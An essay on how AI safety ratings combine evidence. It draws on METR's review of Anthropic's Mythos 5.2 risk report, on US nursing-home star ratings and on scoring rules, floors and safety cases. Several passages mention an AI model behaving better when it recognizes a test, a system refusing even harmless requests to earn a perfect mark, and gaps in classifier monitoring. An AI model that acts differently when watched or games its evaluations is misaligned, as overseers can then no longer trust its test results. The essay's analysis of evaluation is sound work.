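| Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research | The model through its programming interface, a questionnaire, a researcher interview | Could review and edit, with METR signing off |
| Misalignment | The internal Risk Report only | Could redact or veto; made no redactions |

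The misalignment review is the most relevant to the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2, but it rested on the least evidence and predates the model's release. Someone who read that METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk report and tested Mythos 5.2 might reasonably but wrongly assume that METR had spent eleven weeks examining whether the model was misaligned.

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about the pace of research but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't examine that evidence themselves. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible safety reason, and also a commercially convenient one. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it.

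METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know where the public argument is incomplete, but they have to trust METR's account of what the missing evidence shows.

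## US nursing-home stars: inspections combined with self-reports

AI ratings are too new for anyone to have compared them with years of outcomes. Researchers have done this for an older public rating, of US nursing homes. Since December 2008, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main federal health insurance programs, has given homes between one and five stars. The overall rating combines three others:

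| Part | What it covers | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Health inspections | Breaches of federal rules on care, medication, kitchens and residents' rights | State inspectors |
| Staffing | Nursing hours per resident, staff turnover | The home's payroll records; until 2018, its own unverified reports |
| Quality measures | 15 measures, such as falls, pressure ulcers and hospital stays | Ten from the home's assessments of its residents, five from Medicare bills |

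Staffing is implementation evidence and the quality measures are mostly outcome evidence, so the rating relies little on documents. Its weakness is that homes, like AI companies, supply much of the evidence about themselves.

### Starting from the inspection

CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023), a technical guide, sets out three steps:

1. Start with the home's inspection rating.
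2. Add a star if its staffing rating is five stars, and subtract a star if it is one star.
3. Do the same for its quality-measure rating.

The overall rating must stay between one and five stars. A home with one star for inspections can gain only one more from the other two parts together. CMS limits the gain because these parts "should not significantly outweigh the rating from actual onsite visits", where inspectors may have found very serious problems. The rule bases the score on the strongest evidence and limits how much weaker evidence can raise it.

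Inspectors arrive unannounced, about once a year on average, and spend several days in the home. Each problem they find adds penalty points, from 4 for an isolated problem that could cause more than minimal harm to at least 150 for widespread immediate danger. Under CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025), the latest inspection counts for 75 percent and the one before it for 25 percent, with complaint findings from the past three years added.

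CMS then ranks the homes within each state. The top 10 percent get five stars for inspections, the bottom 20 percent get one, and CMS splits the rest evenly among two, three and four stars. If care got worse by the same amount in every home in a state, the inspection stars would stay the same.

CMS's *Care Compare Five-Star Ratings of Nursing Homes* (2026) gives the January ratings of the Alice Hyde Medical Center, a nursing home in Malone, New York. It had three stars for inspections and four each for staffing and quality measures. A four in either category neither adds nor subtracts a star, so the overall rating was three. Before July 2022, CMS also added a star for four-star staffing, so the same ratings would have given the home four stars overall. Here are its ratings beside those of four invented homes.

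| Home | Inspections | Staffing | Quality measures | Plain average | CMS rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice Hyde | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.67 | 3 |
| Home A | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.67 | 2 |
| Home B | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.67 | 5 |
| Home C | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.33 | 5 |
| Home D, with an abuse finding | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.00 | 4 |

Alice Hyde, Home A and Home B have the same average, but CMS's rule gives them three, two and five stars. An average would hide Home A's inspection result almost completely.

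The rule gives Home C five stars despite middling inspections, while its average would round to four. The special limit covers only homes with one inspection star. Staffing and quality measures can add two stars to a home with two or three inspection stars, which is half the distance from one star to five.

Home D shows how the cap for abuse works. If inspectors recently found abuse that harmed a resident, or repeatedly found abuse that could have harmed one, CMS limits the home's inspection rating to two stars and puts a warning icon on its page. The cap applies only to the inspection rating, so a home with an abuse finding can still have four stars overall. CMS gives no stars to homes in its Special Focus program, which is for homes with a record of serious problems. They get a yellow warning sign instead.

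CMS treats missing evidence differently depending on what is missing. A home without an inspection rating gets no overall rating. Since April 2024, a home that fails to submit staffing data has received the lowest possible score for staff turnover, so it can't gain by withholding bad figures. If a home has too few residents for a reliable quality measure, CMS may fill the gap using the state average, which is reasonable because the home hasn't withheld anything.

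### The growth in high ratings

*Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) reports that the share of nursing homes with four or five stars overall rose from 35 to 55 percent between 2009 and 2013. The share with four or five stars for quality measures rose from about 40 to 60 percent, and staffing ratings also rose. Homes reported the data for both of those ratings themselves at the time. Inspection ratings didn't change.

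The inspection stars could not have risen, because CMS fixes how many homes get each inspection rating. The growth could therefore reflect better care as well as inflated reports. *Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2014), a report by Abt Associates, the contractor that helped CMS design the rating, gives a better indication of how much the other parts add. In December 2013, 51 percent of homes nationally had four or five stars overall, while only a third can have four or five stars for inspections.

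Han and colleagues tried to separate real improvement from inflated self-reports using five years of data on 1,219 California homes. If the self-reports were accurate, homes that did well on them should also have done well in inspections. Same-year correlations were only about 0.2, and self-reports had a slightly negative correlation with the following year's inspections. Abt Associates described the national relationship as "modest but positive", which roughly fits the same-year figure.

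They also compared the ratings with complaints and incidents recorded by the state. Homes with the same overall rating differed significantly on this measure, while homes with the same inspection rating did not, even when self-reports had raised the overall rating of some. This comparison favored the inspection rating, because CMS had used some of the same complaints to calculate it.

Homes had a financial motive to inflate their reports. Average profit per resident per day was $10.44 at three-star homes and $16.88 at five-star ones. Han and colleagues found that homes with more to gain were more likely to pick up stars from self-reports. This result is partly built into their measure of potential gain, because a home with five inspection stars has nothing to gain by that measure and can't pick up another star. They estimated that about 6 percent of the homes they considered suspect had likely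 inflated their reports.

### When payroll records replaced self-reports

Under the old system, each home reported its staffing for the two weeks before an inspection. Inspections were unannounced, but homes could sometimes guess when one was due. As the John A. Hartford Foundation summarized the problem, homes could hire extra staff for those two weeks and let them go afterward. A New York Times investigation by Katie Thomas drew attention to it in August 2014. California Healthline's *Medicare Rating System for Nursing Homes Could Mislead Stakeholders, Analysis Finds* noted that hospitals relied on the stars to decide where to refer patients, and investors relied on them to decide which homes to fund.

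CMS switched to daily payroll records to measure staffing in April 2018. KFF Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’* compared the old and new figures for more than 14,000 homes. Seven in ten had lower staffing under the new method, and the average decrease was 12 percent. In the last three months of 2017, a quarter of homes had at least one day with no registered nurse at work.

CMS discouraged the comparison because the two methods cover different periods and count nurses' hours differently. A trade group's senior vice president likened it to comparing Fahrenheit with Celsius. Those differences may well account for some of the 12 percent. But David Grabowski, a Harvard health policy professor, thought the comparison worthwhile because Medicare uses both sets of figures for the same purpose.

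Many homes kept their staffing stars anyway, because CMS was grading them against each other. If every home had overstated its staffing by 12 percent, correcting the figures would have changed no rankings. But grading on a curve also hides that residents have fewer nurses than the public thought.

In July 2018, CMS went further and cut 1,387 of 15,616 homes to one star for staffing, because they had too many days without a registered nurse or couldn't prove otherwise. About half of them lost stars overall, according to KFF Health News' *1,400 Nursing Homes Get Lower Medicare Ratings Because Of Staffing Concerns*, but 79 still had five. Under the three steps, those 79 must have had five stars for inspections, lost one for the staffing failure in their payroll records, and regained it through quality measures, which were based largely on data from the homes themselves.

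### When researchers checked hospital records

The quality measures are harder to verify because homes still report many of them. One way to check these reports is to compare them with hospital bills. If a resident falls, breaks a hip and goes to the hospital, the hospital bills Medicare, and the home is supposed to record the fall.

Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, matched the two sets of records at 13,179 homes from 2011 to 2017. They counted only residents who returned to the same home within a day of leaving the hospital, so the home probably knew what had happened. Homes had reported 60.0 percent of 98,669 falls with major injury and 67.7 percent of 39,894 serious pressure ulcers.

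The next table compares homes that reported few of their residents' serious falls with homes that reported most of them.

| | Reported under 50% of falls | Reported over 80% of falls |
|---|---|---|
| Average share reported | 33% | 94% |
| Serious falls per 100 residents, from hospital bills | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Fall rate on the public website | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Stars for quality measures | 3.69 | 3.52 |
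| Stars for inspections | 2.69 | 2.84 |
| Overall stars | 3.08 | 3.22 |

The two groups had nearly the same rate of serious falls in the hospital data, but the poor reporters looked much safer on the website and had more stars for quality measures. However, they had fewer stars overall, partly because they did worse in inspections, which are the starting point for the overall rating.

The inspections didn't correct the self-reports in the same way for pressure ulcers. Homes that reported the fewest ulcers had more stars for quality measures, for inspections and overall than homes that reported the most (2.90 overall, compared with 2.77). All of these differences are small. Anchoring a score on inspections helps only if the inspections detect what the self-reports leave out.

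CMS's 2023 guide can be used to estimate roughly how much a home could gain by underreporting. Suppose 4 percent of a home's long-stay residents have a fall with major injury in a year. The home gets 40 points for that measure if it reports all of them, and the full 100 if it reports only a third, which lowers its published rate to 1.3 percent. The extra 60 points are about a third of the distance from one quality-measure star to the next. Hiding falls would therefore seldom earn a star by itself, but underreporting on several measures could.

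Careless paperwork, rather than deliberate omission, could explain some of the falls that homes leave out. Seven in ten homes reported less than 80 percent of their falls, far more than the share Han and colleagues suspected of inflation. In states where homes reported a larger share of their falls, they tended to report a smaller share of their pressure ulcers, so an auditor who finds one of a home's measures accurate shouldn't assume that the rest are.

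The underreporting has continued. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) repeated the analysis with more recent data in *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*. A later HHS OIG presentation (2026) puts the number of falls at 42,864 between July 2022 and June 2023. The unreported share ranged from 21 percent in South Dakota to 64 percent in Washington, DC, according to the Long Term Care Community Coalition's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025).

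Homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported their falls. The HHS inspector general concluded that those low rates probably reflect poor reporting, not safer care. A family choosing a home by its fall rate could pick one of the homes worst at reporting falls. CMS agreed to improve the data but has not yet carried out the inspector general's recommendations.

CMS has used outside records to correct another measure, the share of long-stay residents on antipsychotic drugs, which can act as a chemical restraint. Adding insurance data raised the national figure from 14.64 to 16.98 percent. Some of the increase comes from counting prescriptions outside the seven days that the homes' own assessments cover. CMS can also use the new data to identify homes that wrongly recorded residents as having schizophrenia, a diagnosis that removes them from the measure. If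 an audit finds such errors, CMS cuts the home's quality-measure rating to one star for six months.

CMS also raises the thresholds for quality-measure stars every six months, most recently in July 2026, according to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers. Each increase is half the average improvement in scores since the last one. If reported scores rise by an average of 20 points with no change in care, the thresholds rise by 10, so the average home still gains 10 points relative to them.

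### Whether more stars mean better care

Despite these problems, the stars seem to contain some information about safety. The inspector general's companion report found significantly higher rates of serious falls in homes with fewer stars, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *OIG Reports Examine Trends in Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*. This is the best evidence in the rating's favor, because the report used hospital bills, which homes can't edit. The finding doesn't prove that better care caused the difference, since residents of low-rated homes may have been frailer.

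In March 2021, however, a New York Times investigation by Jessica Silver-Greenberg and Robert Gebeloff examined 130,000 deaths from Covid-19 and found that five-star homes had done no better than one-star homes, according to the First Amendment Coalition. Although deaths early in a pandemic are a poor test of ordinary care, because they depend heavily on how far the virus has spread nearby, they are a fair test of whether five stars meant that a home was ready for an emergency.

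The Times also reported that much of the data homes had given CMS was false. In December 2021, it reported that the ratings left out more than 2,700 dangerous incidents. An opinion piece in the trade publication McKnight's called the March article sloppy and said the reporters had misunderstood the rating system, though it criticized the system too. Since January 2023, CMS has displayed findings that a home is disputing, but it doesn't count them in the stars until the dispute ends.

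It is less clear whether publishing the stars improved care. Abt Associates reported in 2014 that homes had improved on all three parts of the rating since it began, and that over five years 49 percent had raised their overall rating while 23 percent had dropped. But much of that improvement was in data that homes supplied, and ratings for quality measures rose sharply after CMS changed the underlying data in 2012. A convincing study would compare hospital bills before and after the ratings began, at homes with stronger and weaker incentives to raise their stars.

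Publishing the ratings did affect where people went. Han and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Werner and others, which found that one-star homes then lost 8 percent of their market share, while five-star homes gained more than 6 percent. If homes with more stars are somewhat safer, this shift helped residents even if no home improved. It also gave every home a stronger reason to make its reports look good.

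### What AI companies don't have

State inspectors can enter any nursing home that takes Medicare or Medicaid money, and federal staff check their work on a 5 percent sample. Frontier AI developers face no equivalent inspections. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official company reports are truthful, and METR needed Anthropic's agreement to get access. Someone building an AI rating could copy CMS's three steps, but would first need a starting point as independent as an inspection.

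Even a legal right to inspect isn't enough if the inspections are late. Routine inspections stopped for more than a year during the pandemic, and the federal budget for them has been flat since 2015 while complaint investigations have risen by more than 20 percent. By 2025, CMS was calculating some ratings partly from inspections more than 45 months old, so it stopped using the oldest ones. AI models change much faster than nursing homes. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 within about half a year, so a yearly inspection could miss a model.

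Researchers could also detect the missing falls because there were tens of thousands of them and hospitals had recorded each one for billing. Nobody keeps comparable records of harm from AI, and even if someone did, a rating of nine companies would give researchers little data. For catastrophic risks, there should be no outcomes to count, because the aim is to prevent them all.

The stars are also relative ratings, which suit their purpose but not a decision to release an AI system. CMS's *Five-Star Quality Rating System* presents them as a way to compare homes and find things to ask about, and advises families to visit. An AI system shouldn't be released just because it is the best of several unsafe ones.

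Nursing homes could add staff for the two weeks that counted, so CMS began collecting payroll records for every day of the year. Similarly, an AI model that recognizes a test can behave better during it. The closest AI equivalent to the payroll records is monitoring of real use, but developers run it themselves, and it can have gaps, as Anthropic's did on its contractor platforms.

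## Reporting rules compared on the same evidence

Independent inspections would give AI raters better evidence, but someone would still have to choose a rule for combining it. The two invented systems that both average 75 show how much that choice matters. System A has marks of 90 for documents, 90 for policy commitments, 80 for controls and 40 for behavior. System B has 60, 70, 80 and 90, in the same order.

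### Five rules for two systems

The last column gives System A's result if its developer skips the behavioral test and the rater simply leaves that mark out.

| Rule | System A | System B | System A, test skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 75 | 75 | 87 |
| Geometric mean | 71 | 74 | 87 |
| Lowest item | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Mean, capped at the behavior mark | 40 | 75 | 87 |
| Mean, with a behavior floor of 60 | Fail | Pass (75) | Pass (87) |

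The plain mean, which the AI Safety Index uses, is right only if a point for documents is worth the same as a point for behavior at every level. A developer can exploit it by improving whatever is easiest to improve.

The geometric mean, which the ProofAgent Index uses, lets high scores offset low ones in proportion rather than point for point. The OECD handbook calls it an "in-between solution" and gives the example of two countries scored on four indicators. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on all four. Both have a plain mean of 6, but the first has a geometric mean of only 2.14. The gap is large because that country's best score is 21 times its worst. System A's best mark is only about twice its worst, so its geometric mean is less than four points below its plain mean.

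If the overall score is the lowest item, as in OpenAI's old scorecard, a 60 for documents counts the same as a 60 for behavior. System B therefore gets 60 for its thin documents, although it behaves well. Its developer could raise that score to 70 by writing better documents. Better documents wouldn't raise System A's score, but its developer could change what counts as an item. If it added an easy behavioral test on which System A scores 100 and averaged the two results, the behavior mark would rise to 70. System A would then beat System B, 70 to 60, and clear the floor of 60.

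Capping the mean at the behavior mark resembles the nursing-home star ratings, which start from inspections and limit how much the other parts can add. A system can't score above its behavior mark however good its documents are, but weak documents can still lower its score, which is why System B gets 75 and not 90. The cap works only if the behavior mark is on a sensible scale. System B got a behavior mark of 90 despite helping with one weapons request in ten, which many people would not consider nearly perfect.

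The same problem affects the floor, a simple form of the veto in the ProofAgent Index. A floor of 60 gives the right order here, but it would pass a system that helped with four weapons requests in ten. A floor of 95 would fail both systems. The builder has to choose the floor based on how much harm a failure could do, and the other marks don't help with that. Above the floor, high marks still offset low ones. If System A improved its refusals from 40 to 60 percent, it would pass with a mean of 80 and rank ahead of System B.

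A floor also gives developers a reason to repeat the test. Suppose a system refuses 55 percent of dangerous requests in the long run, and the test contains 50 of them. The system has about a 29 percent chance of refusing at least 30 and passing. If the developer runs the test three times with fresh requests and reports only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 64 percent. The more a rule depends on one test, the more a developer gains by rerunning that test, choosing an easier one or training the model on its questions.

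### When nobody ran the test

Leaving a missing mark out of the score is the worst of the common conventions, because System A's developer then gains by hiding any behavioral result below 87. Under the lowest-item rule, System A's score doubles if the developer skips the test. If a veto applies only to published failures, a developer can avoid it just as easily by not publishing them.

Filling the gap with an estimate is little better. The OECD handbook quotes two statisticians, Dempster and Rubin, who called the idea "both seductive and dangerous" because it can lull people into believing that the data are complete. If a rater gave System A the same behavior mark as System B, System A would score 87.5 overall. The usual methods for estimating missing values also assume that nobody withheld them because they were bad.

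The remaining options treat the gap as a zero, as unknown, or as a reason to block release.

**Scoring a missing result as zero** removes the reward for hiding a result, since no real result could be worse. But it gives an untested system the same test score as one that helped with every dangerous request. It is also lenient when scores are combined with a plain mean, since System A still gets 65.

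**Treating the missing mark as unknown** is the most accurate rule. If the mark could be anything from 0 to 100, System A's plain mean is between 65 and 90, and its lowest item is between 0 and 80. When builders must estimate, the handbook similarly recommends trying several plausible values and reporting the spread. However, someone compiling a ranking will want one number and may take the middle of the range.

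**Blocking release** works better for decisions than for rankings, because nobody has to guess a missing test result. It can delay a safe system if no good test exists yet. A developer can also get around it with a token test, so the rule needs a minimum standard for what counts as a test.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, based on who can inspect the evidence. If researchers publish enough for others to rerun an evaluation, they can make ordinary claims from it. If only approved reviewers can examine the evidence in confidence, researchers must qualify their claims more. If nobody outside can examine it, the result may appear as background but can't support a claim that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for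 release.

Vishwarupe and colleagues don't address deployment decisions, but a rater could borrow their rule and treat a result that nobody can review as missing. This would be difficult for tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, which are among the most dangerous to share. Confidential review is meant for such cases, but it would need reviewers whom both the developer and the public trust.

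When a test result is missing, the best default is to block the release. The published record should still read "not tested", so that nobody mistakes the missing result for a failure.

### When a high mark should offset a low one

Compensation is easiest to defend when there is an actual exchange rate between the items. The handbook by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives the example of gross domestic product, which can add cars to haircuts because their prices show how much of one people will give up to get the other. No such price shows how many refused weapons requests a whistleblower policy is worth.

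The handbook also gives a strict condition for adding items together. The amount of one item that makes up for a loss in another must not depend on the remaining items. Pollution fails this condition, because in laboratory experiments several acidifying pollutants together harmed plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. Safety evidence probably fails it too. A filter that screens requests matters little if the model refuses every dangerous request, but a great deal if the model refuses only 40 percent of them. The number of extra document points needed to make up for a weak filter therefore depends on the behavior mark.

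The handbook also warns against mixing inputs with outputs, as an innovation index does when it combines research spending with the number of new products. If the aim is to measure performance, only the products belong in the index. Safety policies and controls are largely inputs to safe behavior, so by this reasoning a score for how a system behaves should leave them out. A score could include them if it were meant to measure a company's preparedness instead.

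For goals that must not offset each other, the handbook suggests comparing systems item by item and counting how many items favor each. This fully removes compensation, but with equal weights System A still wins because it leads on documents and commitments, while System B leads only on behavior and they tie on controls. The size of each lead doesn't count, including System B's 50 points on behavior. System B would win only if behavior had more weight than documents and commitments combined. A "non-compensatory" rule may not include a veto, which a builder needs if one failed test should stop a release.

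When ranks are added up, the order of any two participants can depend on who else is included. In one of the handbook's examples, four countries ranked on seven indicators get 13, 12, 11 and 6 points. If the last country drops out, the other three get 6, 7 and 8, so their order reverses. An AI index built this way could get a new leader because the lowest-scoring company stopped taking part.

Builders sometimes give more weight to more reliable data. The handbook warns that this favors whatever is easiest to measure, even though it looks like a way to allow for weak evidence. For AI companies, it would often favor documents, because two raters will usually agree on whether a company has published a safety framework but may well disagree about whether a model's partial refusal counts as help.

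The OECD handbook recommends that builders of composite scores explain their choices, try reasonable alternatives and show how far the ranks move. It doesn't conclude that such scores are invalid. When the alternatives are tried on Systems A and B, System B ranks higher in four cases, System A ranks higher in one, and they tie in one. These results show that the order depends on the builder's judgment, which readers can't tell from the two scores of 75 alone.

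Averaging is much safer when the items are similar. The share of 500 comparable requests that a system refused is an uncontroversial average, but an average that also includes a policy document is problematic.

### Separate records for separate questions

Several proposals avoid the exchange rate by leaving the evidence uncombined. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, recommend three records for each evaluation:

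- **Behavior.** This covers the tasks, the attacks, the number of attempts, the judges and the uncertainty. It also covers whether the model remained useful or refused too much.
- **Provenance.** This identifies the exact model version or the date of access, where each value came from, how anyone altered it and which values are estimates.
- **Assurance.** This names who ran the evaluation, what access they had, how they managed conflicts of interest and what outsiders can inspect.

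The entry on excessive refusal closes a loophole in System A's test that would let the developer get a perfect behavior mark by making the system refuse everything, including harmless questions. A provenance record would also have helped readers of the ten-model audit, whose main table presents many estimates without flagging them.

All three records describe an evaluation, and none has an obvious place for a company's incident plan or its promise to retest the next model. Ulurmak and Kurban want governance reported separately from behavior, so a full report would need a fourth record for company policy.

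Audit cards cover much of the same ground in more detail. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that every evaluation report state who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. For each of these, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limits. They should also say what would make the findings outdated, such as further training or a new use.

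Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on leading models to see how much of this evaluators already report. They gave 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how they did it, but only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on the choice and payment of auditors, on which just three reports had any information.

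These scores measure how thoroughly an evaluator reports, not how good the evaluation is. An evaluator that discloses it had no outside review, and explains why, gets full marks for review. That is sensible for a reporting standard, but an average of audit-card scores would be a poor addition to a readiness score because a developer could gain points by describing a weak test well.

Panels that write medical treatment guidelines often use a system called GRADE to report the certainty of each finding separately from the result. Certainty can be high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and observational evidence usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the grade for problems such as bias, small samples, inconsistent results or patients unlike those the guideline is for. If a drug halved deaths in a weak trial, the panel reports that result with low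 certainty instead of reporting a smaller benefit to allow for the weakness.

A safety report could do the same. System A's failure would get a high certainty grade, because testers watched it help with weapons requests. System B's score of 90 would probably get a lower grade as evidence of safe behavior in use, especially if the model often suspects it is being tested. GRADE also separates certainty from the strength of a recommendation, so a panel can advise strongly against something on weak evidence if the possible harm is severe enough. This separation would suit catastrophic AI risks better than a score that falls as the evidence gets weaker.

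Accountants' distinction between a control's design and its operation would improve the marks for controls. They ask whether the control would prevent a problem if people carried it out properly, then test a sample of cases to see whether people did. SOC 2, a security report that software companies often give customers, comes in two types. Type 1 covers the design of the controls on a single date, and Type 2 adds tests of how they operated over a period, usually several months.

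Anthropic's classifiers could have passed a design review while they weren't running on its contractor platforms. A test of their operation would have found the gap, but only if the auditor had sampled traffic from those platforms. Financial auditing also has a veto, since a US public company can't describe its controls over financial reporting as effective if it has one "material weakness", however well its other controls work.

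### Safety cases and formulas for confidence

A safety case ties each piece of evidence to a particular claim. Lee and colleagues describe it as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, made up of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. For System A, one claim would be that the system won't give useful help with weapons. The argument would be that it refuses such requests, and the evidence would be the refusal test, but the test shows the opposite, so the claim fails. The company's incident plan could support a claim that staff would respond quickly to misuse, but it doesn't show whether the system refuses.

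Engineers developed safety cases for systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants, which they build to a specification. AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, so their list of dangers may be incomplete. Lee and colleagues add that developers often argue that the AI is no worse than the people or software it replaces, even if nobody certified those as safe.

Whoever approves a safety case has to decide how much confidence it deserves, and some researchers have proposed ways to calculate this. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such techniques for NASA. For nine of the techniques, they found examples that produced implausible results. In six, good evidence could hide missing or contrary evidence.

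One of Graydon and Holloway's examples has 21 hazards. A mathematical check of the software shows that the developers have eliminated each of the first 20, while other analysis and testing cover the last. When all the evidence is good, the formula scores the claim that the system is safe at 0.801 out of 1. Graydon and Holloway then changed the evidence on hazard 20 so that it strongly suggested the hazard was still there. The score fell only to 0.765, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable.

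Next they relabeled hazards 1 to 19 as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence about it, and the total dropped to 0.079. The 19 good results had outweighed the bad one only because the analyst had listed them separately. AI raters face the same problem when they decide how many questions to ask about documents.

Paperwork can also make a formula's result misleading. One technique rates a list of hazards using four questions: did someone independent check it, has the company identified the manager responsible, do records show who attended the hazard workshops, and is there information on the staff's competence? Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long history of incompetence, one of whom checks the other's work. An analyst could still answer yes to all four questions, because a record of incompetence is information about competence. The technique would then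 give the list a very high confidence rating.

Graydon and Holloway argue that proponents of these techniques have yet to show that the results are trustworthy, though they don't reject the underlying probability theory. They suggest checking whether different analysts get similar answers and whether systems assigned higher confidence have fewer accidents. Other researchers have since designed a method that they say avoids these counterexamples. Avoiding them is a good start, but it doesn't show that the method predicts accidents.

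### A dashboard with a worst-case switch

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to address four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) describes a public dashboard that rates models on all four and lets users change how it combines the results. The dashboard comes from the research group EuroSafeAI and isn't an official EU rating.

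The dashboard uses only behavioral evidence, so no document can raise a score. It draws 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks. The original wording of each item doesn't count toward the score, because models may have seen it in training. The researchers test each item under four variations, such as a change of tone or a follow-up asking the model to reconsider. They also place each item in a longer scenario with invented documents and some pressure to comply.

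In the average view, all of these results count. In the worst-case view, only the model's lowest score on each item counts. Switching to the worst case lowers the scores of the 18 models by between 14.8 and 36.6 points, and it separates three models that look identical on average:

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash (Alibaba) | 72.3 | 49.3 |
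| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (Meta) | 72.4 | 35.8 |

The worst-case view is more relevant for a persistent attacker, who needs only one wording that works. Like OpenAI's worst-category rule, it also gets harsher as the number of chances to fail grows. If a model had an independent 10 percent chance of failing each of five versions of an item, it would fail at least one version of 41 percent of the items.

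The switch still allows some compensation, because the dashboard takes the lowest score for each item and then averages across items. A model that always fails a few very dangerous requests can make up for it with high scores on milder ones. "Worst case" is therefore a much weaker standard here than in OpenAI's old rule.

Some of the drops may also come from the rewriting. A human checker judged that 83 percent of 96 sampled rewrites tested the same harm as the original, but only 67 percent of those about manipulation did. In that category, a model's worst score may therefore sometimes come from a question that tests a different harm.

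A slider lets users decide how much a model's capability should count against it. The formula is a weighted geometric mean:

Score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here, s is the safety score, c is the model's score on a general capability index, and w is the weight the user chooses. Only behavior affects the ranking when w = 0, and only capability does when w = 1, so the least capable model then ranks first. The slider makes clear that the ranking depends on a judgment about how much more harm a capable model could do.

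Z.ai finished behind Meta in the AI Safety Index but is well ahead of it on the dashboard, at 59.3 to 33.9. But the researchers tested Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.1 8B, so the dashboard doesn't supply the Muse Spark benchmark results that the Index lacked.

Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and then rate their own understanding. Twenty said they understood what a score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small and the researchers recruited whoever was convenient, but the result suggests that people can learn to read a score from a clear display without learning its limits.

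### The case for a single number

People who use safety evidence often have to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a model or whether a hospital should buy a system. Forty separate findings don't settle that decision, and they let a company advertise only the most favorable one, which is harder to do with an overall grade.

Readers also want to compare systems. The OECD says its own composite indexes are "much easier to interpret" than a search for a common trend across many indicators, but that users often misread them when their construction isn't transparent. Readers can rank two systems without weights if one is at least as good as the other on every item. Systems A and B each do better on at least one item, so ranking them requires weights, and a table of four figures won't help a reader who has time to look at only one.

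Grades also create pressure. The OECD handbook describes a long dispute over whether to combine indicators. Supporters argue that a single summary score attracts the media and, through them, policymakers. The nursing-home star ratings support that argument, since one-star homes lost residents and five-star homes gained them. Whether the pressure improves safety depends on what raises the grade most easily.

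Zach Stein-Perlman had to defend this choice when he relaunched AI Lab Watch's company scores. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why the site then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed real information and were much better than nothing or any existing substitute, and that he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value.

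A commenter called habryka, who had helped design the site, defended the scores as a guide to the rest of the content. Readers facing a huge amount of prose could use them to go straight to the places where companies differed most or where a score was especially low or high. This is a good argument for a score that links to its evidence, but a weaker one for a score copied into a headline.

Another commenter, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown but wanted the percentages removed. When others disagreed, he asked what a score of 100 percent, 50 percent or 37 percent would mean. Nobody answered him in the discussion shown on Stein-Perlman's page.

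A composite score is harder to interpret than a single test result. If a system refuses 37 percent of a set of requests, the number has a plain meaning and someone else can check it, but a 37 percent score that combines weighted policies, tests and disclosures has no unit. Such a score could still be useful for comparing companies or tracking one over time, as long as the method stays the same. Graydon and Holloway make a similar point about safety cases, where a reader without a decision rule can't tell whether 80 percent confidence is too little, just enough or more than enough to put a system into service.

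A yes-or-no decision needs a single answer, but that answer can come from a short list of conditions that the system must meet, rather than from an average. The list can show the result beside each condition. A regulator could still publish a separate score for comparing companies, provided that a high score couldn't overturn a failed condition.

### A sample report for System A

The report below applies that approach to System A. The details are invented to fit System A's four marks, and the test uses the earlier comparison's 60 percent floor, although a real floor for weapons help should be much higher. The report has no overall score, so if the developer raised its document mark from 90 to 100, only the document entry would change.

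| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | **Do not release.** The system failed a required test. |
| **Failed test** | The system refused 200 of 500 requests for weapons help, or 40 percent, with one try per request. The attack success rate was 60 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 56 to 64). The evaluator set the floor of 60 percent refused before testing. |
| Certainty of this finding | High. Testers observed the failures directly, with all safeguards on. |
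| Not tested | Repeated attempts, use of outside tools, and whether the model recognized the test. |
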